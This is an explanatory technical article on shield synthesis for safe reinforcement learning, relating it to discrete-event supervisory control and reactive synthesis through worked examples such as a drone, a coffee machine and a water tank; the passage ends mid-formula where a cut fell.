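# Shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning and its relation to discrete-event controller synthesis

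## What are the plant, the learned controller and the shield?

Shielding prevents a controller trained by machine learning from issuing commands that could lead to harm. The *plant* is the system under control together with its surroundings, such as a delivery drone and the wind and buildings around it. The *learned controller* is a program that has learned by trial and error which command to give the plant at each time step. The *shield* is a much smaller component that an algorithm constructs before the system runs, from a formal statement of what must not happen and a simplified model of the plant. While the system runs, the shield restricts or checks the controller's choice at every step so that no command that could break the requirement reaches the plant.

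The arrangement makes sense because nobody has verified the learned controller. It is often a large neural network that performs its task well on average but is very hard to prove anything about. The requirement "never hit a building" is short, though, and a component that enforces only that requirement can be simple enough to verify.

### How the controller learns

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by means of a score. In each step the controller receives the plant's current *state* and chooses an *action*; the plant moves to a new state, and the controller receives a number, the *reward*. (The reinforcement-learning literature calls the controller the agent and the plant the environment.) For the drone, the state might be its cell on a map grid and the actions north, east, south and west. Delivery brings a large positive reward and every step on the way a small negative one. A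 *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected *return*, the sum of all rewards with later ones counting for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

The usual mathematical model of this setting is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines it as a finite set of states, a starting state, a set of actions, a reward function and a transition function. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, which depends only on the current state and action. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review article in *Communications of the ACM*, gives the example of a drone beside a building in a southwest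 wind. If the drone flies north, it reaches the intended cell with probability *p*, and the wind pushes it into the building with probability 1 − *p*. The controller starts training without knowing *p*, so it has to estimate the consequences of its actions from experience.

Learning from data is the first source of trouble, because the controller has no data on actions it has never tried. Training therefore includes *exploration*, in which the controller deliberately tries actions whose results are still uncertain. Some of those actions are unsafe, and the controller finds out which by taking them. Unsafe actions do no harm in a simulator, but on a physical drone they can destroy the drone or injure someone.

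A large negative reward for every crash helps, but it does not rule crashes out. The penalty arrives only after a crash, and it is one term among others in the return that the controller maximises. Suppose a shortcut between two buildings saves 2 points per flight but leads to a crash once in a thousand flights, and the penalty for a crash is 1,000 points. The expected penalty is 1 point per flight, so the best policy by this score takes the shortcut. Raising the penalty to 10,000 points raises the expected penalty to 10 points per flight, which makes the shortcut a bad choice, but the controller needs a reasonably good estimate of the crash rate to learn this. After 200 flights through the shortcut, there is about an 82% chance that it has not crashed even once, in which case its data contain no evidence of a drawback.

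Small experiments support this. In the 2018 AAAI version of the paper by Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, a simulated robot had to visit coloured regions of a 9×9 grid without hitting walls. Without a shield, it still received negative rewards, whether the penalty for unsafe actions was ordinary or large. In another of their simulations, a neural network learned to steer a car around a block, with a penalty and a restart after each crash. Its accumulated reward rose over time, but the car was still crashing when the simulation ended. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result in a grid world with slippery ground and lava, where the unshielded controller settled at a reasonable reward but kept violating the safety requirement throughout training.

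These are toy worlds, and the result does not hold in every case. In one drone demonstration in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the unshielded controller eventually learned to avoid a second drone, but it learned this by colliding with that drone. Good performance in training also does not prove that the next flight will be safe. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives another reason to doubt trained policies, which is that the simulator differs from the real machine.

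In reward shaping, engineers adjust the reward to favour safe behaviour, for example by adding penalties. They can also give the controller a separate measure of unsafe behaviour to keep within bounds. Shielding instead leaves the objective unchanged and stops unsafe actions from reaching the plant.

### Where the shield sits

A shield can be placed at either of two points in the loop. A *pre-shield* acts before the controller chooses an action. At the start of each step, it reads a summary of the plant's state and outputs a list of the actions that are safe there. The controller, which reads the full state, picks one action from the list, and the plant executes it. The shield then reads which action the controller picked so that it can update its own small memory.

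A *post-shield* acts after the controller has chosen from all its actions. It receives the chosen action and the summary of the state, and passes the action to the plant unchanged if it is safe or replaces it with a safe one if it is not. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the controller submit a ranking of several actions. The shield then takes the first safe action in the ranking, or supplies one of its own if they are all unsafe.

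In either position, the shield doesn't need the reward or most of the information the controller uses. The drone's destination and the air temperature may matter for a quick delivery, but they don't affect whether the drone is about to hit a wall, so the shield's summary can leave them out. The plant receives a single action and carries it out, whether the controller or the shield chose it.

The choice between a pre-shield and a post-shield is mostly practical. With a pre-shield, the controller always chooses among the safe actions itself, but the learning algorithm has to accept a list of forbidden actions as an extra input. Several common algorithms have versions that accept such a list. A post-shield is easier to attach and works even on a finished policy that no longer learns. It has to stay attached after training, because the policy may still choose the unsafe actions that the shield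 was replacing. Many papers use the older names, "preemptive" for the pre-shield and "post-posed" for the post-shield.

A shield could prevent every mid-air collision by keeping the drone on the ground. Shields must therefore meet a second requirement, known in the literature as *minimum interference*. A shield may forbid an action only if that action could endanger safety.

### What a shield enforces

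An algorithm that constructs a shield needs the requirement in a precise form, which depends on the kind of requirement. A *safety property* states that something bad never happens, for example "the drone never collides with a building". Once the drone has hit a building, no later behaviour undoes the violation. Formally, every sequence of events that violates the property has a finite beginning after which every possible continuation also violates it.

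A *liveness property* states that something good eventually happens, such as "the drone eventually reaches its destination". No finite flight violates this property, because a drone that has circled for an hour may still arrive in the next minute. Adding a deadline turns it into a safety property. "The drone reaches its destination within 30 minutes" is violated once 30 minutes have passed without the drone arriving. Shields typically enforce safety properties. Liveness properties are awkward for them because the controller has never definitely failed at any point during a run, so any intervention may come too early.

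A *specification automaton* turns a safety property into something a machine can check step by step. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, use a traffic light where a highway crosses a farm road. They set three requirements:

- The two roads never have green at the same time.
- When an emergency vehicle approaches, both roads have red.
- Green never passes straight from one road to the other, without a step in which both have red.

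A table of permitted combinations is enough for the first two requirements. The third requires memory because it depends on what the lights showed in the previous step. The automaton provides this memory through three ordinary states, "highway green", "farm road green" and "both red", and it also has an error state. In each step it reads the emergency signal and the two lights. From "highway green", it stays there if the highway light remains green and no emergency vehicle is coming, moves to "both red" if both lights turn red, and otherwise enters the error state. A run of the junction satisfies the specification exactly when the automaton never enters the error state. The specification deliberately leaves the length of the green phases and the flow of traffic to the controller.

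### Games, adversaries and the need to look ahead

The automaton detects a violation, but whether a violation can still be avoided depends on what the plant can do next. Shield synthesis models this as a *two-player game* in which the system and the environment alternate forever, with the system choosing actions and the environment choosing how the plant responds. In a *safety game*, the system wins if the play visits only safe states. A strategy for the system is winning if it succeeds against every possible sequence of moves by the environment.

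Removing the probabilities from an MDP turns it into such a game. Suppose a drone tries to fly north in the wind. In the MDP it goes straight with one probability and drifts northeast with another, while in the game the environment player picks one of the two outcomes. This player is called the *adversary* because of a modelling assumption that it may make the worst available choice at any time. A strategy that wins against the adversary also works against real wind, whatever its pattern, as long as the model includes everything the wind can do. This is useful when there is too little data to estimate the probabilities. The drawback is that rare gusts are treated the same as everyday breezes, which can make the shield very cautious.

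Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a car heading for a cliff to explain why a shield has to look ahead. With invented numbers, suppose the car travels at 20 metres per second and receives a new command every second. On a dry road it can brake at 5 metres per second squared and stop in 40 metres. On a wet road it may brake at only 4 metres per second squared, and then it needs 50 metres to stop. A monitor that raised the alarm when the front wheels crossed the edge would act too late, and so would one that checked a single step ahead and intervened 20 metres from the edge. At 45 metres nothing bad has happened yet, but no command can save the car if the road turns out to be wet, so that state counts as already lost in a worst-case analysis.

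The shield has to act even earlier. At 65 metres from the edge, the car can still stop if it brakes now. If it holds its speed for another second, it will be 45 metres from the edge and too close to stop. So the shield has to reject the learned controller's proposal to "hold speed" at any distance below 70 metres. The states from which the system player can stay safe forever, whatever the adversary does, form the *winning region* of the game. The shield allows only actions that are certain to keep the plant inside this region.

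### Where shields come from

Bloem and colleagues devised shields in 2015 for reactive systems, which respond continuously to inputs, and in particular for hardware designs rather than machine learning. Some designs are too complex for a full correctness proof, and others contain bought-in components whose source code the buyer never sees. A shield needs only the few critical properties, whereas reactive synthesis, which generates a correct design automatically from its specification, needs a complete description of the desired behaviour, which can be as hard to write as the design itself. Earlier methods of enforcing properties at run time would halt a faulty program or hold back its actions until they proved safe. Neither is possible for a traffic light, which has to show a signal at every moment.

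Alshiekh and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning in a 2017 preprint, which presents both the pre-shield and the post-shield; the 2018 AAAI version keeps only the post-shield. Bloem and colleagues had assumed that the design was correct and treated its errors as exceptions, but a controller in training routinely tries unsafe actions. The new shields also needed an *abstraction*, a coarse finite model of what the plant can do, because the rule that a car must stay on the road does not specify its braking distance. Nathan Fulton and André Platzer independently developed a related method for continuous systems, in which a theorem prover provides the guarantees.

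Classical controller synthesis, which predates shielding, also treats control as a game between two players, the system and a hostile plant. The algorithm computes the whole controller in advance, and that controller then issues every command. A shield is computed in a similar way, but it shares control of the plant with a third party, the learned controller, which chooses most of the actions. The learned controller is unverified, and the synthesis algorithm does not produce it and cannot predict its actions.

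## How is a controller synthesised offline for a discrete-event system?

Two research communities have studied the problem with only two parties, a controller and a plant, largely separately. Control engineers work on *supervisory control*, which Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham founded in 1987. Computer scientists work on *reactive synthesis*, which goes back to a problem that the logician Alonzo Church posed in 1957. In both fields, the algorithm either returns a controller that meets the requirement or reports that none exists. However, a supervisor in Ramadge and Wonham's sense only forbids events, while a controller from reactive synthesis sets every command.

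### The plant and the supervisor

A *discrete-event system* has separate states and moves from one to another when an event occurs. In a factory, the events might be a robot picking up a part or a conveyor stopping. *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis* (Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues, 2016) explains the theory with a coffee machine that is either idle or busy. When the user presses the button (event *c*), the machine becomes busy. It can then grind (*g*) and brew (*b*) any number of times and in any order. Delivering the cup (*r*) makes it idle again. Pressing the button while the machine is busy has no effect.

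The formal model of the plant is a finite automaton:

G = (X, x₀, Xₘ, E, δ)

Here X is the set of states, x₀ the initial state and E the set of events. The transition function δ gives the next state for a state and an event. It is undefined where the event cannot physically occur, for example delivering a cup while idle. The modeller also chooses a set Xₘ of *marked states*, which represent a completed task. In the coffee machine, the idle state is marked. L(G) is the set of all finite strings of events that the plant can generate, and Lₘ(G) is the set of those that end in a marked state. The string *cgbbr* belongs to both sets, while *cgb* belongs only to L(G), because it ends before the cup is finished.

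Without control, the machine can brew without grinding or deliver an empty cup. The requirement allows two recipes: one grind followed by two brews or, for a stronger cup, two grinds followed by three brews. A control program can switch the grinder, brewer and delivery on and off, so *g*, *b* and *r* are *controllable* events. It cannot stop the user from pressing the button, so *c* is *uncontrollable*.

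A *supervisor* S is a function that maps every string *s* of past events to a set S(*s*) of enabled events, which must include all uncontrollable events. Each time the plant generates an enabled event, the supervisor observes it and issues a new set. Ehlers and colleagues compare supervisors to parents because they can disable controllable events but cannot force any event to happen.

When a supervisor enables several events at once, the plant picks one of them. The model contains no probabilities, preferences or rule for this choice. Ehlers and colleagues suggest thinking of the plant as a semi-autonomous system. A learned controller could make the choice that the model leaves open.

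### The coffee machine under supervision

For the two recipes, the most permissive supervisor enables the following events. The table leaves out strings with extra button presses, which change nothing.

| Events so far | Enabled events | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| none | *c, g, b, r* | only *c* can occur in the idle state |
| *c* | *c, g* | grinding comes first |
| *cg* | *c, g, b* | both recipes are still open |
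| *cgb* | *c, b* | the weaker recipe needs another brew |
| *cgbb* | *c, r* | the weaker recipe is complete |
| *cgg* | *c, b* | no recipe has a third grind |
| *cggb* | *c, b* | the stronger recipe needs two more brews |
| *cggbb* | *c, b* | the stronger recipe needs one more brew |
| *cggbbb* | *c, r* | the stronger recipe is complete |
| *cgbbr* or *cggbbbr* | *c, g, b, r* | the machine is idle again |

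The first row lists three events that cannot occur in the idle state. Enabling them does no harm, so a supervisor that forbids as little as possible leaves them enabled.

The supervisor leaves the plant a choice only after *cg*, when the machine can either grind again for the strong coffee or brew the weaker one. Ehlers and colleagues let the plant choose "randomly", perhaps based on features that the model leaves out. The supervisor also has to count grinds and brews. The two-state plant does not track these counts, so a specification automaton does, much as the traffic light automaton records which road last had green.

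### What a supervisor can enforce

The strictest supervisor disables every event it can. If the plant can still break the requirement under it, no supervisor can prevent this, so it is easy to check whether safety alone is achievable. But the strictest supervisor is rarely useful. On the coffee machine, it would leave only the button working, so the user would never get a cup.

Supervisory control rules this out with a second requirement, *non-blocking*. Write S/G for the plant under supervision and pre(K) for the set of all beginnings of the strings in a set K, including the complete strings. A supervisor is non-blocking if

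L(S/G) = pre(Lₘ(S/G)).

In words, every string that can occur under supervision is the beginning of some string that ends in a marked state. A blocking supervisor can leave the plant in a *deadlock*, an unmarked state where no event is possible, or in a *livelock*, where events keep occurring but the plant can no longer reach a marked state. The coffee machine with only its button enabled is in a livelock after the first press.

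Non-blocking requires only that a way to finish the task always exists, not that the plant takes it. In the coffee machine with the supervisor from the table, the model allows a user to press the button forever, giving an endless run of *c* events in which the machine never grinds a bean. The supervisor is still non-blocking because *g* stays enabled throughout.

Uncontrollable events add another limit. Let K be the set of completed runs that the supervisor is meant to leave possible, and let Eᵤ be the set of uncontrollable events. K is *controllable* if

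pre(K)Eᵤ ∩ L(G) ⊆ pre(K).

pre(K)Eᵤ stands for every string in pre(K) followed by one uncontrollable event. The condition means that if the plant has stayed within the allowed behaviour and an uncontrollable event can occur next, the resulting string must also be allowed. Otherwise the supervisor would have to block an event it cannot block. Schmuck, Moor and Majumdar (2019), in *On the relation between reactive synthesis and supervisory control of non-terminating processes*, use the same condition for systems that run forever and note that it is identical to Ramadge and Wonham's original.

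The two recipes satisfy this condition, because the only uncontrollable event is the button press and the allowed behaviour includes a button press at every point. If *g* were uncontrollable, the machine could grind a third time after *cgg*, and no supervisor could prevent it. An uncontrollable *b* would allow brewing straight after the button press, and an uncontrollable *r* would allow an empty cup. The synthesis problem has no solution in any of these cases.

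### Computing the largest controllable behaviour

The standard algorithm first combines the plant with the specification automaton. Each state of the combined automaton records both the state of the machine and how far the current recipe has got. The algorithm then removes states for two reasons:

- An uncontrollable event leads from the state to a forbidden or already removed state.
- The remaining states offer no path from it to a marked state.

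Removing one state can make another unacceptable, so the algorithm repeats both checks until neither removes a state. It must stop because there are finitely many states and it never puts one back. Computing the winning region in a safety game works backwards in a similar way.

A small change to the coffee machine shows how the two checks interact. Suppose that after a second grind the grinder sometimes grinds a third time by itself, and that this event is uncontrollable. No recipe has three grinds, so the algorithm removes the state after *cgg*. The supervisor must then disable *g* after the first grind. The weaker recipe still works, and the algorithm stops.

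If the specification allows only the stronger recipe, the algorithm again removes the state after *cgg*. This time the state after *cg* has no way to finish a cup, so the algorithm removes it too, and then the state after *c* for the same reason. Because the uncontrollable event *c* leads there from the idle state, the algorithm must also remove the idle state. That is the initial state, so no supervisor exists. A supervisor could avoid blocking only by allowing the second grind, which would be unsafe.

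When a solution exists, there is always a largest one, which allows everything that any other solution allows. This is because the union of two solutions is also a solution. Let K₁ and K₂ be controllable sets of completed runs that both satisfy the specification. Any string that begins a run in their union also begins a run in K₁ or K₂. Suppose it begins a run in K₁. If an uncontrollable event can follow, the longer string also begins a run in K₁, because K₁ is controllable, and so it begins a run in the union. The same argument works for K₂, so the union is controllable. The union also satisfies the specification, and every string that begins one of its runs can still be completed. This works for any number of sets, so the union of all the solutions is itself a solution. It is called the *supremal controllable sublanguage*, and the supervisor that achieves it is *maximally permissive*.

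Although a supervisor is a function of the whole history, Ehlers and colleagues prove that a maximally permissive one only needs to track the current state of the combined automaton. If two histories lead to the same state, the same sequences of events can follow, so the supervisor can allow the same events after both.

### Reactive synthesis

Church's problem concerns a device that, at each step, reads an input and sets an output, which may depend on all inputs so far. Reactive synthesis constructs such a device from a requirement on the resulting infinite sequence of inputs and outputs. J. Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber published a solution in 1969, and Michael Rabin another in 1972. In the late 1980s Amir Pnueli, Roni Rosner and others argued for treating the problem as a game between the device and its environment.

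In its basic form, the problem has no separate model of the plant. The plant is an opponent that can send any input at any time. A requirement is *realisable* if some device satisfies it against every sequence of inputs. Realisability is stronger than satisfiability, which means only that at least one sequence of inputs and outputs meets the requirement.

Ehlers and colleagues use the coffee machine to show how easy the difference is to miss. The button is now an input, and the grinder and brewer are outputs. The requirement is that after every button press the machine grinds for two steps, starting with the step of the press, and then brews for three steps with the grinder off. Suppose the user presses the button in steps 1 and 2. The grinder must then be off in step 3 because of the first press and on because of the second. No controller can do both, so the requirement is unrealisable,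 although it is easy to satisfy if the user presses the button only once.

Designers can repair the requirement by letting the machine delay the next cup, so that grinding and brewing only have to follow *eventually*, or by adding an *assumption* that nobody presses the button while the machine is working. The assumption is reasonable if the machine locks or ignores the button during that time, and it then restores some of the information that a plant model would have provided.

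Reactive synthesis normally returns a single strategy, whereas supervisory control returns the most permissive supervisor. They differ because a requirement that something eventually happens may have no most permissive finite controller. Suppose a machine must eventually make coffee. A controller can satisfy this by making coffee at once or after any finite number of steps. A finite automaton that allows all of these delays also allows waiting forever, which breaks the requirement. For any finite controller that does satisfy the requirement, there is another that waits one step longer, so none of them is the most permissive.

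Merging solutions fails here because the requirement is a liveness property. Merging does not fail for non-blocking, which requires only that the machine can still make coffee. A machine that waits forever with its grinder enabled meets that condition at every step.

Ramezani, Krook and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Case Studies of Reactive Synthesis and Supervisory Control*, modelled the same problems in TuLiP, a reactive synthesis tool, and Supremica, a supervisory control tool. In the first case, two players take turns removing one, two or three sticks from a pile of seven, and whoever takes the last stick loses. In TuLiP they wrote logical formulas over four variables, which record the number of sticks left, whose turn it is and how many sticks each player takes. In Supremica they drew an automaton with two locations, one for each player's turn, and added a variable for the sticks.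 They made the first player's moves controllable and the second player's uncontrollable. They marked the state where no sticks are left and it is the first player's turn, because the second player must then have taken the last stick and so lost.

Both tools found the same strategy, in which the first player takes two sticks and then always leaves exactly one after the opponent's reply. This is the only winning strategy, so the game could not show how the tools differ in permissiveness. Ramezani and colleagues say that a supervisory tool generally produces all winning strategies, while a reactive tool produces only one. This is true for games like theirs, which always end, but the waiting example shows that it cannot be true for every liveness requirement.

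In Ramezani and colleagues' second case, a self-driving car must keep a safe distance from a manually driven car on a two-lane circular road. If the other car could do anything, no strategy that moves the self-driving car could rule out a collision. They therefore assume that the other driver keeps a safe distance and signals before changing lanes. They also require the self-driving car to drive at some point, because it could otherwise stay parked.

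### From supervisor to strategy

Ehlers and colleagues translate the basic supervisory problem into reactive synthesis, extended with an explicit plant and a requirement for the most permissive strategy. They first build the safety requirement into the plant by combining the plant with the specification automaton and marking only the states that complete an allowed run. Non-blocking is then the only requirement left, because a non-blocking supervisor must avoid every state from which no allowed run can be completed.

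The construction then turns each step of the plant into two moves of a game. In a state *x*, the system player selects either a controllable event possible there or a special move ⊥, which enables no controllable event. If the system player selects *g*, the environment player chooses between *g* and any uncontrollable event possible in *x*. If the system player selects ⊥, the environment player can choose only an uncontrollable event, and if there are none, the game returns to *x* so it does not get stuck. A strategy may allow several moves at once, just as a supervisor may enable several events.

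The last step expresses non-blocking as a formula in *computation tree logic*, a logic for statements about the possible futures of a system:

AG EF *acc*

The label *acc* marks the accepting states, which are the plant's marked states. AG means "at every point of every run", and EF means "some continuation eventually reaches", so the formula requires that a marked state always be reachable. For formulas of this form, Ehlers and colleagues prove that if any strategy works, there is a unique most permissive one, and it depends only on the current state. This strategy corresponds exactly to the maximally permissive supervisor, and each can be computed from the other. The translation also takes little computation, since a plant with *n* states and *m* controllable events becomes a game with roughly *n*(*m* + 2) states.

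The connection with supervisory control does not extend to reactive synthesis in general. Many requirements have no most permissive strategy, so Ehlers and colleagues define the broader problem of deciding whether one exists and, if so, computing it. They leave this problem open.

### Plants that never stop

Schmuck, Moor and Majumdar compare the two fields for processes that run forever. They model the plant as a set A of infinite event sequences, which can express liveness properties of the plant, such as "a busy machine always becomes idle again". The requirement, called the *guarantee*, is another set of infinite sequences. A most permissive supervisor does not always exist for such processes either, for the same reason as in the waiting example.

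In reactive synthesis, a controller must usually satisfy the condition "if the assumption about the plant holds, then the guarantee holds". It can satisfy this condition by making the assumption false. Suppose a coffee machine must keep delivering cups, on the assumption that the user keeps refilling the beans, and its controller operates the lock on the bean hatch. If the controller locks the hatch permanently, the user can no longer refill the beans, so the assumption fails and the controller meets its specification without making any more coffee.

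Schmuck and colleagues give an abstract example in which a standard algorithm does this. The controller repeatedly reaches a point where it can take either of two branches. The first fulfils both the plant's assumption and the guarantee, and the second fulfils neither. Both count as winning, and the algorithm picks the second.

Supervisory control excludes such solutions through its version of non-blocking for infinite runs. Let L be the set of infinite sequences that the supervisor permits. L and A must be *non-conflicting*:

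pre(L) ∩ pre(A) = pre(L ∩ A)

This means that whatever has happened so far under supervision, the plant can still continue in a way that fulfils its own liveness properties. Locking the bean hatch forever violates this condition, because no continuation contains any more refills. To enforce the condition, the supervisory algorithm needs four nested loops, one more than the reactive algorithm. In the two-branch example, the supervisory algorithm takes the branch that fulfils the guarantee.

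Researchers in reactive synthesis have approached the same problem by restricting which assumptions are allowed. An assumption is *non-falsifiable* if the environment has a strategy that makes it true whatever the controller does. "The user keeps refilling the beans" is falsifiable if the controller can lock the hatch. "If the hatch keeps opening, the user keeps refilling the beans" is non-falsifiable, because the user can refill the beans every time the hatch opens. This assumption remains true even if the controller keeps the hatch locked, so the controller must still meet the guarantee.

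The non-conflicting condition still relies on some cooperation from the plant. Schmuck and colleagues adapt an example from earlier work by Moor and others, in which the plant repeatedly chooses between branches A and B and has to complete one of them again and again. A supervisor that permanently forbids the last step of branch B is non-conflicting because branch A remains open. But if the plant's choices do not account for the ban, it may choose B every time and never complete a branch. Supervisory control excludes this with a stricter condition on the plant, *strong non-anticipation*, under which the plant can always fulfil its own liveness properties whatever the supervisor forbids later.

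Under these conditions, Schmuck and colleagues can translate reactive and supervisory problems into each other. To solve a reactive problem with supervisory methods, they treat inputs as uncontrollable events and outputs as controllable ones, compute a supervisor, and then restrict it to one output at a time. Some reactive problems have no supervisory solution, because non-conflict is a stronger requirement than the reactive problem imposes. A supervisory problem can be translated into a reactive one if the plant has no liveness properties of its own, or if the plant is strongly non-anticipating and controllable and uncontrollable events alternate. If events alternate and the plant has no liveness properties, the two algorithms reduce to the same computation with two nested loops.

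Reducing a supervisor's choices to one by picking an arbitrary enabled event each time can bring back a conflict with the plant's assumptions. The standard algorithm for infinite runs avoids this because its supervisor enables controllable events only if they bring the plant closer to its goal or if the plant has just reached it. A more permissive supervisor may not avoid it. In the example with the two branches, a maximally permissive supervisor exists and enables both. The guarantee then holds only because the model assumes that the plant will take the good branch again and again. If the plant always takes the other branch, the guarantee fails even though the supervisor works correctly.

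## How is a safety shield computed?

Safety games avoid the problem of the coffee machine that may wait forever. If the system player can win a safety game, there is a single most permissive winning strategy. According to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on the safety of autonomous systems, this strategy depends only on the current state of the game. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner identify this strategy with the minimally interfering shield in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026).

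Computing a shield therefore means solving a game. Alshiekh and colleagues build the game from two automata, one for the requirement and one for the plant, and illustrate each step with a hot water tank.

### The requirement as an automaton

The tank holds 100 litres, and a heater keeps the water warm. Nobody knows in advance how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, so a learned controller operates the inlet valve and tries to find out which levels use little energy. Once a second it chooses "open" or "close". An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and a closed valve lets in nothing. Users draw 0 to 1 litre per second. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep every new setting for at least three seconds.

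Alshiekh and colleagues write these requirements in *linear temporal logic*, a language for statements about sequences of steps. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". The rule for a valve that closes is

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)).

In words, if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for the two steps after that. A second formula applies the same rule to opening, and two more require the level to stay above 0 and below 100.

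A standard algorithm translates such formulas into a specification automaton. For the tank, the automaton has six ordinary states, which record whether the valve is open or closed and whether it has been that way for one step, two steps, or at least three. It enters its error state if the valve changes too early or if the level is below 1 litre or above 99 litres. This leaves a margin of one litre at each end of the tank, which affects the thresholds below.

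Many requirements need less memory than this. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) mentions shields that enforce only invariants, such as "two robots never collide". An automaton for an invariant needs just one ordinary state and the error state.

### The plant as an automaton

The specification automaton contains no information about how fast the tank fills, so it is not enough to determine that a level of 98 litres is dangerous just after the valve has opened. The abstraction supplies this information. An *observer function* maps each full state of the plant to a *label*, the summary that the shield uses. For the tank, the label is the level in whole litres, and the abstraction has one state for each of the 100 possible values and leaves out energy use.

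With the valve open, the level rises by between 0 and 2 litres per step. With the valve closed, it falls by between 0 and 1 litre. If the tank holds between 50 and 51 litres, opening the valve can lead to a reading of 50, 51 or 52, and closing it to a reading of 49 or 50. Any other reading sends the abstraction to a separate error state, which means the plant has behaved in a way the model excludes.

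Formally, an abstraction must not reach this error state on any sequence of labels and actions that the real plant can produce. It may allow sequences that the real plant never produces. The tank model, for example, lets demand jump between 0 and 1 litre per second at every step, although real users probably behave more regularly. The lecture slides *Safety and Reliability for Learning Systems* (Ehlers, 2019) give the general rule that the model may overestimate what the plant can do and the specification may be stricter than necessary. Both kinds of error make the shield more cautious without endangering safety.

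The tank's abstraction is easy to write by hand, but a moving vehicle's has to be computed. Ehlers uses a vehicle that drives at constant speed in a square area and can only steer. Its state consists of two coordinates and a heading, all continuous. To get a finite model, a program divides the possible states into cells. For each cell and steering command, it then finds every cell the vehicle could be in at the next step, adding an error term if the dynamics are partly unknown. Ehlers lists three tools that do this and warns that the resulting models are often very large. Dividing the state space into cells gives up some permissiveness, but Könighofer and colleagues point out that no algorithm can compute a maximally permissive enforcer for every system with continuous dynamics.

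### The safety game

Each state of the game pairs a state of the specification automaton with a state of the abstraction, so the tank has 6 × 100 = 600 ordinary pairs. Alshiekh and colleagues merge all pairs in which the specification has failed into a single error state, and all pairs in which the plant has broken the abstraction into a single *paradise state*, which brings the total to 602 states. The system player always wins from the paradise state.

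The paradise state is necessary because without it the environment player could break the rules of the model, for example by making the tank overflow with the valve closed, and no shield would exist. With the paradise state, the system player only has to be safe against plants that the abstraction covers, so the shield's guarantee holds only for those plants.

In each round, the environment player picks a label *l*, which stands for what the shield reads from the plant, and the system player then picks an action *a*. The game moves from its current state *g* to the next state, δ(*g*, *l*, *a*).

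This game does not model the learned controller. The 2015 version for hardware designs, by Bloem and colleagues, had a component that tracked properties they assumed the design to satisfy. Once the design could no longer guarantee those properties, the shield could do anything. Another component recorded whether the shield's output matched the design's. Alshiekh and colleagues omit both components because they assume nothing about which actions the controller will propose.

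### Finding the winning region

At the start, the algorithm treats every state except the error state as safe. It then repeatedly removes states from which the environment player can force the play out of the remaining set. Write W₀ for the initial set. Each round computes

Wᵢ₊₁ = { *g* in Wᵢ : for every label *l* there is an action *a* with δ(*g*, *l*, *a*) in Wᵢ }.

A state stays in the set if, whatever the environment player does, the system player can respond in a way that keeps the play inside the set. As when computing a supervisor, the algorithm repeats this check until a round removes no states. The remaining set is a *fixpoint* of the rule and is the winning region W.

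For the tank, it is easier to start each round with the action. Alshiekh and colleagues do this in their diagrams, where each arrow is labelled with an action and the level that follows, and the controller's side also moves first in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. A state then stays in the set if some action keeps the play inside the set at every level that can follow. This changes where a round begins, but the moves alternate as before.

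The tank needs just two rounds of removals:

1. A valve that has been closed for one or two steps has to stay closed for another step, in which the level can drop by 1 litre. If the level is below 2, it may fall below 1, so these states go. A valve that has been open for one or two steps has to stay open, which can add 2 litres, so these states go if the level is above 97.
2. A valve that has been closed for one step at 2.5 litres may now reach one of the removed states, because after the next step it may have been closed for two steps at 1.5 litres. The algorithm removes the states with one closed step and a level below 3. In the same way, it removes the states with one open step and a level above 95.

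The next round removes no states. At 3.5 litres, a valve that has been open for a long time can stay open, and at 95 litres, one that has been closed for a long time can stay closed. Both states still have one safe action, so they remain in the winning region.

The following table works out the whole result from the tank's numbers, using exact levels in litres.

| Valve setting so far | Levels in the winning region | "Open" is safe | "Close" is safe |
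|---|---|---|---|
| closed for three steps or more | 1 to 99 | up to 93 | from 2 |
| open for one step | 1 to 95 | always | never |
| open for two steps | 1 to 97 | always | never |
| open for three steps or more | 1 to 99 | up to 97 | from 4 |
| closed for one step | 3 to 99 | never | always |
| closed for two steps | 2 to 99 | never | always |

Alshiekh and colleagues highlight two of these thresholds. The shield never lets the valve open when the level is above 93 litres. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three steps, which add 3 × 2 = 6 litres if the inflow is at its maximum and nobody draws water. From 93 litres the level can reach 99, which the specification automaton still accepts. From 94 litres it can reach 100, and the controller could not close the valve in time.

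The other threshold is 4 litres. Once the valve closes, it must stay closed for three steps, during which the tank can lose 3 litres. From 4 litres the level can fall to 1, which is still acceptable, but from 3.5 litres it can fall to 0.5, which is too low. The shield therefore keeps an open valve open until the level reaches 4 litres.

A valve that has already been closed for three steps no longer has to stay closed. The shield lets it stay closed until the level drops below 2 litres, then forces it open. This is early enough because the level cannot fall while the valve is open, since at least 1 litre flows in per second and at most 1 flows out. If inflow and outflow are equal, the level may stay at 1.5 litres indefinitely, and the shield then keeps the valve open for as long as it does.

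Without the three-step wear rule, opening would be safe at up to 97 litres and closing at 2 litres or more. Adding the rule changes these limits to 93 and 4 litres, even though it doesn't involve the water level.

### From the winning region to the shield

The last step turns W into a device that can run alongside the controller. A pre-shield in game state *g* that reads label *l* outputs the set

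allowed(*g*, *l*) = { *a* : δ(*g*, *l*, *a*) is in W }.

The controller's choice from this set determines the next game state. The set contains both actions at 50 litres when the valve has been closed for a long time, but only "close" at 95 litres.

A post-shield also receives the controller's proposed action *a* and outputs a single action:

output(*g*, *l*, *a*) = *a*, if δ(*g*, *l*, *a*) is in W;
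output(*g*, *l*, *a*) = *a*′, otherwise.

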